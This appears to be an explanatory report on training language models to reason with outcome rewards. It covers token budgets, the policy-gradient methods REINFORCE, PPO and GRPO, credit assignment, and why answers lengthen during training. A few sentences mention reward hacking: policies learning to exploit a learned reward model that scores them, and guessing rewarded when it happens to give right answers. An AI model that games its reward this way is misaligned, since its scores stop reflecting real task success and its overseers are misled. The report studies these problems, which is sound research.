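# Training language models to reason at length with outcome rewards and token budgets

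## Language models, reinforcement learning and the kinds of token budget

Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards trains language models to reason in writing. The model writes out its working and then an answer, a verifier checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce text that led to right answers. AI companies have used the method since 2024 to build what they call reasoning models. Each additional word of working takes computing time and memory, so whoever trains or runs such a model has to limit its length. Researchers call several of these limits "token budgets", although they work in different ways and the model learns different things under each.

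### From a problem to a checked answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split it differently. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the release notes for a 2026 model, the current tokenizer produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than the one in the company's older models. A limit of 8,000 tokens therefore allows about as much text as 6,150 tokens did with the older one.

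Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software samples one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A model that has written 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes all of them as input when it produces token 5,001, so later steps can use intermediate results written earlier. The reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought.

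In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If three tokens in a row have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the policy writes that string 36% of the time.

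Models acquire these probabilities in stages. They first learn to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was initially trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. All later training is called post-training. One form of it, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers token by token, so someone has to supply those answers. In reinforcement learning, the developers supply only problems and a way to score attempts, and the model learns from its own attempts.

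In this report, the base model is the model from which reinforcement learning starts. Many papers reserve the term for a model that has had only its initial training. DeepSeek started one of its runs from such a model, whereas *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a model that first went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, the second on long worked solutions.

One example is a problem published by DeepSeek, which asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. Setting a = 3 gives a numerical answer that can be checked. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction to reason first and then answer, with tags marking the two parts. Squaring twice turns the equation into x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, which factors into (x² + x − 2)(x² − x − 3) = 0. The quartic has four real roots, which sum to 0.

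That sum is wrong because squaring an equation can add false solutions. A more careful attempt includes substituting each root into the original equation, which shows that only x = 1 is a solution. This check takes extra tokens. In DeepSeek's excerpt, a partly trained model derives the general form of this quartic, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the original equation.

Each complete attempt sampled during training is a rollout. The software draws tokens at random, so 16 rollouts of one problem are usually 16 different texts. A verifier, the program or model that checks the final result, compares each answer with the reference answer, here 1. The outcome reward is a single score for the whole rollout, here 1 for the careful attempt and 0 for the one that answered 0. In the Kimi team's notation, the reward is r(x, y, y\*), where x is the problem, y the model's answer and y\* the reference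 answer. The reward does not take the chain of thought, z, as an input.

A third rollout could solve only the first factor, discard its negative root, and still answer 1. It would receive the same reward as the careful rollout. A fourth rollout that was correct but cut off halfway would receive no reward. Algorithms such as GRPO use a single reward per rollout to train thousands of tokens. GRPO does this by comparing several rollouts of the same problem.

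In practice, rewards often depend on slightly more than the outcome. DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

### Which tasks have a verifier

Mathematics problems with a definite answer are easy to verify, since a program can extract the answer from an agreed place and compare it with the correct one. For code, the verifier runs the submitted program on a set of tests. An incorrect program still gets the full reward if it fails only on untested inputs. Many coding problems on the web come without tests, so the Kimi team built a method to generate them.

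Even in mathematics, checking the final answer may not show whether the model solved the problem. The Kimi team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from its training set, because a model can guess the answers to the first two and a simple answer check is weak evidence that a proof is valid. It also had a model guess answers without reasoning, and dropped any problem that the model guessed correctly within eight tries. Software can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language such as Lean.

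Writing has no comparable test. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to build a dependable reward for such tasks, and warned that a model in training can learn to exploit another model that scores it. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human-made examples and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Software engineering results can be verified, but checking each one took so long that DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning there.

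### Five limits called a token budget

Suppose a model has a context window of 32,000 tokens and a completion cap of 8,000 tokens, and is prompted to think for 2,000 tokens. Its developers want rollouts to average 3,000 tokens over training, and each update uses 512 rollouts (16 for each of 32 problems), as in DeepSeek's training.

| Limit | In the example | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
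|---|---|---|---|
| Completion cap | 8,000 | Tokens generated in one rollout | Software cuts the rollout off |
| Context window | 32,000 | Tokens read and written, together | The model can take in no more text |
| Target length in the prompt | 2,000 | Tokens of thinking requested | Nothing, unless training has attached a consequence |
| Average length over training | 3,000 | Mean length of many rollouts | Training pushes lengths down, but no single rollout has to stop |
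| Tokens per training update | About 1.5 million | Tokens processed for one change to the model | The update needs more memory or time, or has to skip tokens |

Papers conflate the completion cap and the context window more often than any other pair of token budgets. With a cap of 8,000 tokens and a window of 32,000, a rollout on a 500-token problem reaches the cap at 8,500 total tokens, leaving most of the window empty. If the prompt contains a 26,000-token document, only 6,000 tokens remain, so the window ends the rollout before the cap does. In both cases, the verifier receives an attempt with no answer.

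Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use "token budget" for the cap. The Kimi team describes scaling the "context window" of its reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens. A survey, *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), lists context window and maximum rollout length as separate dimensions. Separating them is safer because the two can differ widely. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.1 a context window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

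Stating a token target in the prompt does not enforce it. If the prompt asks for 2,000 tokens and the model answers correctly after 2,600, well within the cap and the context window, a pure outcome reward still gives full credit. Training on that reward alone therefore gives the model no incentive to meet the target. Some evaluation measures do penalize overruns. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes one that gives a correct answer no credit if it exceeds the user's stated length, and a softer one that reduces the credit exponentially. Turning the 2,000-token target into a cap would be stricter still, because generation would have stopped 600 tokens before the model reached its answer.

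Under a budget on average length, some rollouts can exceed the budget if others are short enough. For example, rollouts of 1,000, 1,500, 2,500 and 7,000 tokens meet an average budget of 3,000. Tokens saved on easy problems can therefore be used on hard ones. A cap of 3,000 tokens per rollout would have cut off the longest one, which may well have been the only one that needed the extra length.

Unlike the other budgets, the number of tokens per update need not affect the length of any answer. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the model write full rollouts and the verifier score them in full, but compute the update from a random subset of the tokens. A token with a one-in-two chance of selection counts double when selected, which keeps the update correct on average. Always keeping the first half of each rollout would also save computation, but the model would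 never learn from the part where it checks its work and states its answer. One version of their method cut a random length off the end of each rollout. It matched ordinary training on mathematics while using about half the tokens, and reduced peak memory by 18% and the time spent computing updates by 29% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Why the limits exist

Generation is slow because the model has to run once for each token, one after another. It can take around 70% of total training time, according to a profile that Sang and colleagues cite.

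Length also increases the computation needed for attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. That is 2 million for 2,000 tokens, 32 million for 8,000 and 512 million for a full 32,000-token window. The rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to length. Going from 2,000 tokens to 8,000 therefore multiplies the comparisons by 16 and the rest by 4, so total computation grows by a factor between 4 and 16.

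Long rollouts also delay training. In the simplest arrangement, an update cannot begin until every rollout in the batch has finished. If 511 rollouts end after 2,000 tokens and one continues to 8,000, the batch takes roughly four times as long as it would have without the longest rollout, and most of the hardware sits idle while that rollout finishes. A cap on rollout length limits this delay. Some research now focuses on these long-tail rollouts, including *RollVerify* (2026). To address the delay, the Kimi team reused large chunks of earlier rollouts instead of generating each long attempt from scratch.

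Zhu and Li describe how reasoning models produce long, repetitive chains of thought even for trivial questions, which also adds cost and delay for users. This is known as overthinking. Setting a token budget is difficult because useful checking and useless repetition cost the same per token. In the square-root problem, for example, a budget could easily cut the check that rules out the false roots.

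### A short history

An early version of the idea needed only ordinary fine-tuning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a chain of thought for each question in a set, kept the chains that ended in the correct answer, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write new chains. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

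They also showed that discarding failed attempts approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Problems the model never solved contributed nothing to its training, which limited how much it could improve. To get around this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write a justification, and then trained it on that text as if there had been no hint.

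OpenAI brought large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought to public attention on September 12, 2024, when it released a preview of its model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem. The announcement did not describe the training algorithm, and OpenAI showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original.

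The training method became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek and the Kimi team each published a detailed report. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, and its single-try AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek capped completions at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the same competition. The Kimi team also saw answers lengthen during training, and added a length penalty to the reward to slow the growth.

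By 2026, customers could choose how much a model thinks. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and Docker's documentation shows that OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5.6 family, also take a named effort level. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, the model still thinks about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level. A separate number in the request sets a hard limit on the combined length of the thinking and the reply.

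## How one reward for the whole answer trains a long chain of reasoning

Training has to turn the verifier's single score for a rollout into a change in the probability of every token. It usually does this with a policy gradient method such as REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO. These methods differ mainly in what they compare the reward with.

### From expected reward to token updates

The goal of training is to maximize the expected reward, meaning the average score over all the problems and all the rollouts the model might write. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, write it as

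J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here θ is the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers), x is a problem from the training set, and y is a whole rollout, including both the chain of thought and the answer.

The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Nobody can differentiate a verifier that compares strings or runs tests, but the derivation never needs to. For a single problem, J is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all possible rollouts, where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of r(y)·∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y), that sum is again an average over the model's own rollouts:

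∇J = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token:

∇J = E[r(y) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The software samples some rollouts. For each token in them, it moves the parameters in the direction that makes that token more likely in its context, by an amount proportional to the reward of the whole rollout. This method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

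REINFORCE is noisy. If a model solves a problem nine times in ten, the nine successes all get the same push upward and the failure gets none. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 from every reward gives an advantage of 0.1 for each success and −0.9 for the failure, so the unusual rollout gets the most weight in the update. The baseline does not change the gradient on average, as long as it does not depend on the rollout being scored. This is because the probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1, so the terms ∇log π(y) average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant leaves the average at zero.

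### PPO's value model and GRPO's group

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), learns its baseline by training a value model alongside the policy. The value model predicts, from an unfinished attempt, the reward still to come. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction. If a good idea raises the predicted reward from 0.25 to 0.60, the advantages of its tokens add up to 0.35. If a later slip lowers the prediction to 0.10, the advantages of its tokens add up to -0.50. Tokens in the same attempt can therefore receive different advantages, even though the verifier scores only the end.

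PPO also uses each batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, and repeated updates can push it much too far. PPO therefore uses clipping, which tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50, the incentive to raise its probability disappears once it reaches 0.60. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with clipping averaged 0.82 and the version without any restraint on the updates averaged −0.39.

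*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value model. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because its predictions have to be accurate at every token but only the last token receives a reward. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and uses their mean reward as the baseline. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, this leaves two sets of model weights in memory instead of three, but practitioners usually sample many more rollouts per problem.

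GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts of the square-root problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.577. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

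Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If 400 of the correct rollout's 3,000 tokens follow from a sign error that the model later corrects, those 400 tokens also get 1.73. If an incorrect rollout contains 2,000 tokens of flawless algebra and then keeps a false root, the algebra gets −0.577. The credit assignment problem is to work out which parts of a rollout deserve credit or blame for its result, and GRPO does not try to solve it within a rollout.

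Tokens with the same advantage can change by different amounts. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push on the raw score behind a sampled token's probability is the advantage times one minus that probability. With an advantage of 1.73, a token that had probability 0.30 gets a push of 1.21, while a routine token that had probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.017 and barely changes.

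Comparing rollouts also removes some of the misplaced credit. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the first GRPO update on a problem equals

σ × (average push from correct rollouts − average push from incorrect rollouts)

where σ is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G for k correct rollouts out of G. If all four rollouts of the square-root problem open by squaring both sides in the same words, that opening gets 1.73 once and −0.577 three times, which sums to zero. Only what differs between correct and incorrect rollouts has a lasting effect.

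The formula also shows how much each problem counts. In a group of 16, σ is 0.50 when half the rollouts are correct and 0.24 when only one is, so the evenly split problem has about twice the pull. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The multiplier becomes σ², and the evenly split problem has more than four times the pull. Dividing therefore favors very hard and very easy problems, relative to simply maximizing accuracy. (The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which influences how long answers become.)

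### Groups with equal rewards

If all four rollouts score 0, or all four score 1, each score equals the group mean and every advantage is 0. The group then contributes nothing to the update, though it took as long to generate as any other. The same happens when the completion cap cuts off every rollout in a group.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 5%, that is 81% for groups of 4, 44% for groups of 16 and 4% for groups of 64. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems. Other researchers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick expect 44% of the problems to give no signal with groups of 8, and 17% with groups of 64. The model had failed or succeeded in all 64 attempts on 11.2% of the problems, so larger groups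 would help little there.

As the model learns to solve more problems, more groups are all correct, so each batch contains fewer useful problems and the updates become noisier. The usual remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The software samples extra problems, discards the groups that are all correct or all incorrect, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. In tests on a 32-billion-parameter base model, four other changes to GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its effect on its own could be larger or smaller. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on the same filter.

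Generating rollouts that are then discarded takes computation, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also points out. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 one-parameter policies in place of a language model, dynamic sampling learned fastest but drew 3.5 times as many samples. *DAPO* argues that a batch usually has to wait for its longest rollouts anyway, so the extra sampling need not add much time. Dynamic sampling keeps problems the model never solves from taking up room in the batch, but it doesn't help the model learn to solve them.

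### Outcome rewards and their relatives

The terms "outcome reward", "process reward", "learned reward model" and "preference reward" describe different aspects of a reward, and a single system can combine several of them, although researchers often contrast outcome rewards with the other three as if all four were alternatives.

| Term | What it specifies | On the square-root problem |
|---|---|---|
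| Outcome reward | The score depends only on the final result | 1 for the answer 1, otherwise 0 |
| Process reward | Each step gets its own score | A low score for the step that keeps a false root |
| Learned reward model | A trained network produces the score | 0.8 for a solution that resembles good ones |
| Preference reward | The score comes from comparisons between answers | A higher score for the solution that people prefer |

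GRPO works with any of these reward sources. The original experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model. *DAPO* replaced it with a rule that compares answers, to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO. It normalizes the step rewards across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the rewards from its own step onward. If three steps have normalized rewards of 1.0, −1.5 and 0.5, their tokens receive advantages of 0, −1.0 and 0.5. The bad middle step now gets the lowest advantage, but it still cancels the credit for the good step before it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate arrangement with a label after every k steps.

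The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Reward models trained on step labels were significantly better at picking a correct solution out of 500 than those trained on outcomes. The experiment tested how well the reward models ranked finished solutions but did not train a policy on their scores, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

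### Whether an outcome reward is enough

The argument that outcome rewards suffice has four premises:

1. The verifier scores results correctly.
2. The model produces some correct rollouts.
3. Useful steps are more common in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones.
4. With enough rollouts, accidental credit and blame average out.

If all four hold, training makes useful steps more likely without anyone having to label them.

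A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* identifies these false positives as the main weakness of checking final answers. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, looked for lucky answers by cutting correct rollouts off after 90% of the thinking and letting the model finish them again. For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct. Training discourages guessing when it succeeds less often than the model's rollouts do on average. If guessing works 10% of the time on a problem where the model succeeds 40% of the time, guesses get a negative advantage on average. But on a problem where the model succeeds only 5% of the time, the same guessing is better than average, so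 training reinforces it. This is a good reason to remove guessable problems, as the Kimi team did.

Correct rollouts may also be too rare. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct rollout, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Larger groups, easier problems and supervised fine-tuning beforehand all help, but some successes do not guarantee stable training. Cheng and colleagues ran outcome-only reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model that could run code, starting from checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 passes over its fine-tuning data. The runs from the pass-1 and pass-16 checkpoints collapsed, even though the pass-16 checkpoint had higher single-try accuracy than the pass-8 checkpoint.

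Long rollouts mix good and bad steps, which is the objection to premise 3. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, located the first error by hand in 100 incorrect rollouts and found it at widely varying positions. All the sound reasoning before the error gets the same penalty as the error itself. But the premise only requires a difference in how often a step occurs in correct and incorrect rollouts. Suppose 10 of 20 rollouts are correct, so the advantages are 1 and −1, and a certain sign error occurs in 2 of the correct rollouts and 5 of the incorrect ones. The error is reinforced twice and penalized five times, so the net effect is to suppress it.

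The gradient reinforces steps that raise the chance of success for the model being trained, so whether a step is useful depends on the model. Substituting the roots back into the original equation is good practice, but if a model makes more mistakes in the substitution than it catches false roots, training will make the check less frequent. The model may then lose a habit that would have helped later.

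Two theoretical results seem to disagree about how many rollouts are needed to average out the noise. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, and it requires data that cover the steps a better policy would take. In their bound, the number of rollouts that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the steps could require eight times the data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that a verifier trained on step labels needs about 6.7 times fewer examples than one trained on outcome labels for a 20-step chain, and 21.7 times fewer for a 100-step chain.

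The results are compatible, since a factor of 21.7 at 100 steps is well within a polynomial bound. Outcomes contain the necessary information, but extracting it takes more examples as chains get longer. Whether outcome rewards are worth the extra examples depends on how hard each kind of label is to get. A program can easily check a final answer, whereas a step label requires an expert or another model, either of which can be wrong. The method Jia and colleagues analyze fits step rewards to a fixed dataset. GRPO does not do this, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that GRPO uses the information efficiently.

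### Finer credit assignment in 2026

The most direct way to find out whether a step helped is to have the model finish the problem many times from before the step and from after it, then compare the results. VinePPO (2024) estimates the value of each step this way. The number of extra tokens grows quickly with the length of the reasoning. For a rollout of 20,000 tokens split into 20 equal steps, sampling 8 continuations after each step but the last adds about 1.5 million tokens, 76 times the length of the rollout, if each continuation is as long as the part of the original it replaces. Qian and colleagues consider this prohibitive for modern long reasoning.

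Their own method, double-rollout estimation, cuts each rollout at a single point, 90% of the way through its thinking. It generates 8 endings from there and replaces the original reward with the average score of those endings. For the 20,000-token rollout, this adds roughly 16,000 tokens, which about doubles the number generated.

In the four-rollout example, suppose that 6 of 8 new endings are correct for the rollout that scored 1, while one of the rollouts that scored 0 gets 4 of 8 and the other two get none. The rewards become 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The second rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to 0.58 because its reasoning was promising and only the ending failed. The method then replaces that ending with one of the correct ones before training on the rollout. All the tokens in a rollout still share one advantage, so the method estimates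 the rollout's overall quality better but does not separate its good steps from its bad ones.

Trained this way, Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, reached 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% under GRPO and 89.6% before training. Increasing GRPO from 16 to 128 rollouts per problem took eight times the compute per update and raised its score to just 91.9%. A larger group gives a more accurate baseline, but each rollout's reward stays as noisy as before. Two endings per rollout were enough to reach 94.6%. The position of the cut mattered more than the number of endings: keeping 99% of the thinking gave 90.6%, since the answer had often appeared by then, and keeping 25% or less made the model worse than before training.

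Other results showed smaller gains or none. A Qwen model of similar size reached 90.0% on AIME 2026, against 89.0% for GRPO, and Nemotron scored 70.7% on one coding test, against 70.9% for GRPO. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the same tests, which inflates every method's results.

Xiong and colleagues use continuations to build preferences between steps. They take 4 steps per problem, sample 2 candidates for each, and use 8 continuations per candidate to estimate its chance of leading to a correct answer. If the two estimates differ enough, they train the model to prefer the better candidate. A small model generates many of the continuations to save time. The resulting system was more accurate than baselines trained on outcome rewards, but it also split planning and execution between two policies, so the step preferences may not account for the whole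 gain.

Methods that use less compute generate no extra text and instead reweight the tokens using the model's own uncertainty. He et al. give a theoretical reason for this: a token choice can carry no more information about the final reward than the entropy at that position. If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even choice. Most tokens in a derivation are nearly certain, so they can deserve little credit. A high-entropy token may also deserve little credit, since an uncertain choice between two synonyms has no effect on the answer.

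To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on one class of tokens at a time. For correct rollouts, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy. For incorrect rollouts, training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times faster than training on low-entropy tokens. In their "signed-capacity" view, the reward sets the direction of an update and entropy limits how much credit a position can hold.

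The resulting method, HAPO, enlarges the advantage at high-entropy positions and shrinks it elsewhere. With the paper's settings, the change is at most 10%, so an advantage of 1.73 ends up between 1.56 and 1.90. HAPO averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO, 47.2% for DAPO and 47.9% for the best of the other entropy-based methods. Other methods therefore achieve most of HAPO's improvement over GRPO.

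*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by the gap between the two most probable tokens. In a rollout with an advantage of 1.73, the method assigns credit of 0.74, 1.48 and 2.97 to tokens with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20. In rollouts with a negative advantage, it reduces the penalty on uncertain tokens, whereas HAPO increases it. Both methods beat plain GRPO, so it remains unclear how to distribute the penalty within a failed rollout.

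The margin method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 29.4% to 35.95%, with gains for all five random selections of training problems. Its answers averaged 3,275 tokens, compared with 1,208 under GRPO. Answer length and score were strongly correlated across the ten training runs (0.87), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better credit assignment from the effect of longer answers.

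## Why reasoning grows longer under an outcome reward

An outcome reward does not depend on length, yet some models trained with one come to write far longer answers. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO for 10,400 updates, or 1.6 passes through its training problems. As its AIME score rose about fivefold, its average response on the training problems grew steadily longer. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training.

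The model's wording changed too. *DeepSeek-R1* counts ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and finds that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the model had learned to solve harder problems by thinking for longer. That may be true, but accuracy and length can also rise together for separate reasons.

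| Explanation | What lengthens the answers | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful computation | Rollouts that check or backtrack are correct more often, so training reinforces those habits | Correct answers lengthen, and growth slows once extra tokens stop helping |
| Division by length | GRPO penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one | Wrong answers lengthen most, and growth shrinks when the division is removed |
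| Negative rewards | Under some PPO settings, a longer wrong answer has a lower loss | Length grows even on problems the model never solves |

### Checking and backtracking

Training reinforces steps that occur more often in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones. If checking the roots by substituting them back into the square-root equation is one of these steps, the check becomes more common, and answers grow by the number of tokens it takes.

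If this happened in R1-Zero, its correct answers should have grown, and they did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 problems from the MATH competition dataset to R1-Zero and its base model. Correct answers averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after. Incorrect answers went from 1,039 to 8,206, so both kinds became about eight times as long. Part of the growth in correct answers occurred because R1-Zero also solves harder problems, which tend to need longer solutions.

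The reflective words are weaker evidence. The base model wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each question that had prompted some reflection. On nearly half of these questions, answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This comparison may understate the value of reflection, because a model is more likely to reconsider when an attempt has gone wrong. Still, counting "wait" is a poor way to measure reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) found that the related model DeepSeek-R1 often returned to formulations of a problem it had already explored, and that thinking beyond a certain length could lower its accuracy.

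Accuracy can also rise without longer answers. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly with PPO and raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 52.0% to 77.4%. Its answers shortened and then lengthened, but never exceeded their original length, and it used the word "recheck" no more often. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), answers to the same test averaged 433 to 557 tokens across the reinforcement learning runs, compared with 466 for the base model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median lengths fell when Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B were trained to write code.

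### GRPO's division by length

The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token's share is the advantage divided by the number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.577, each token is pushed down by 0.000577 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.0000577 when it has 10,000. A short correct answer likewise gets a stronger upward push per token than a long correct one. GRPO therefore favors shorter answers among correct ones and longer answers among incorrect ones.

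Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the completion cap, instead of the rollout's length. With a constant of 10,000, each token of a wrong answer in the four-rollout example gets −0.25/10,000, however long the answer is.

They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH problems and a reward of 1 or 0. Length rose with reward under both, so the division cannot explain all of the growth. But under GRPO the answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly leveled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this late growth. Dr. GRPO also made incorrect answers on the test problems substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra mathematical pretraining. Accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, as usual, and Dr. GRPO removed much of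 the rise in length.

Replications with PPO do not rule out this bias. Liu and colleagues found that the PPO code in all five open-source projects they examined divided by response length, although the PPO formula does not.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because correct and incorrect rollouts contribute about equally to the gradient. But equal and opposite contributions can still change length, because their effect also depends on how much length varies among correct answers and among incorrect ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts that answers will lengthen on hard training sets until the model solves most of the problems. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler method also produced longer outputs when trained on both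 correct and incorrect answers than when trained on correct ones alone.

It is unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each rollout as a unit and shows no division by length, but the training code may have differed. The bias also favors short correct answers, so it cannot directly explain why correct answers became eight times as long. It could explain this indirectly, because a habit of writing at length that persists in failed attempts can carry over into successful ones.

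### Negative rewards in PPO

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth to how PPO spreads a final reward over earlier tokens. A token's advantage includes the changes in predicted reward at later tokens, each multiplied by a factor λ for every token in between. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the effect of a final reward on a token 100 positions earlier is reduced to 0.6% of its original size.

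Suppose a wrong answer receives a reward of −0.5, the value model predicts roughly 0 throughout, and λ = 0.95. The token advantages add up to about −0.5/(1 − 0.95) = −10, however long the answer is. Averaged over 1,000 tokens that is −0.01, and over 10,000 tokens it is −0.001. PPO's loss is the negative of this average, so the longer wrong answer has the lower loss. For a positive reward, the shorter answer has the lower loss. At λ = 1 this effect of length disappears, but errors in the value model's predictions add up over the length of the answer.

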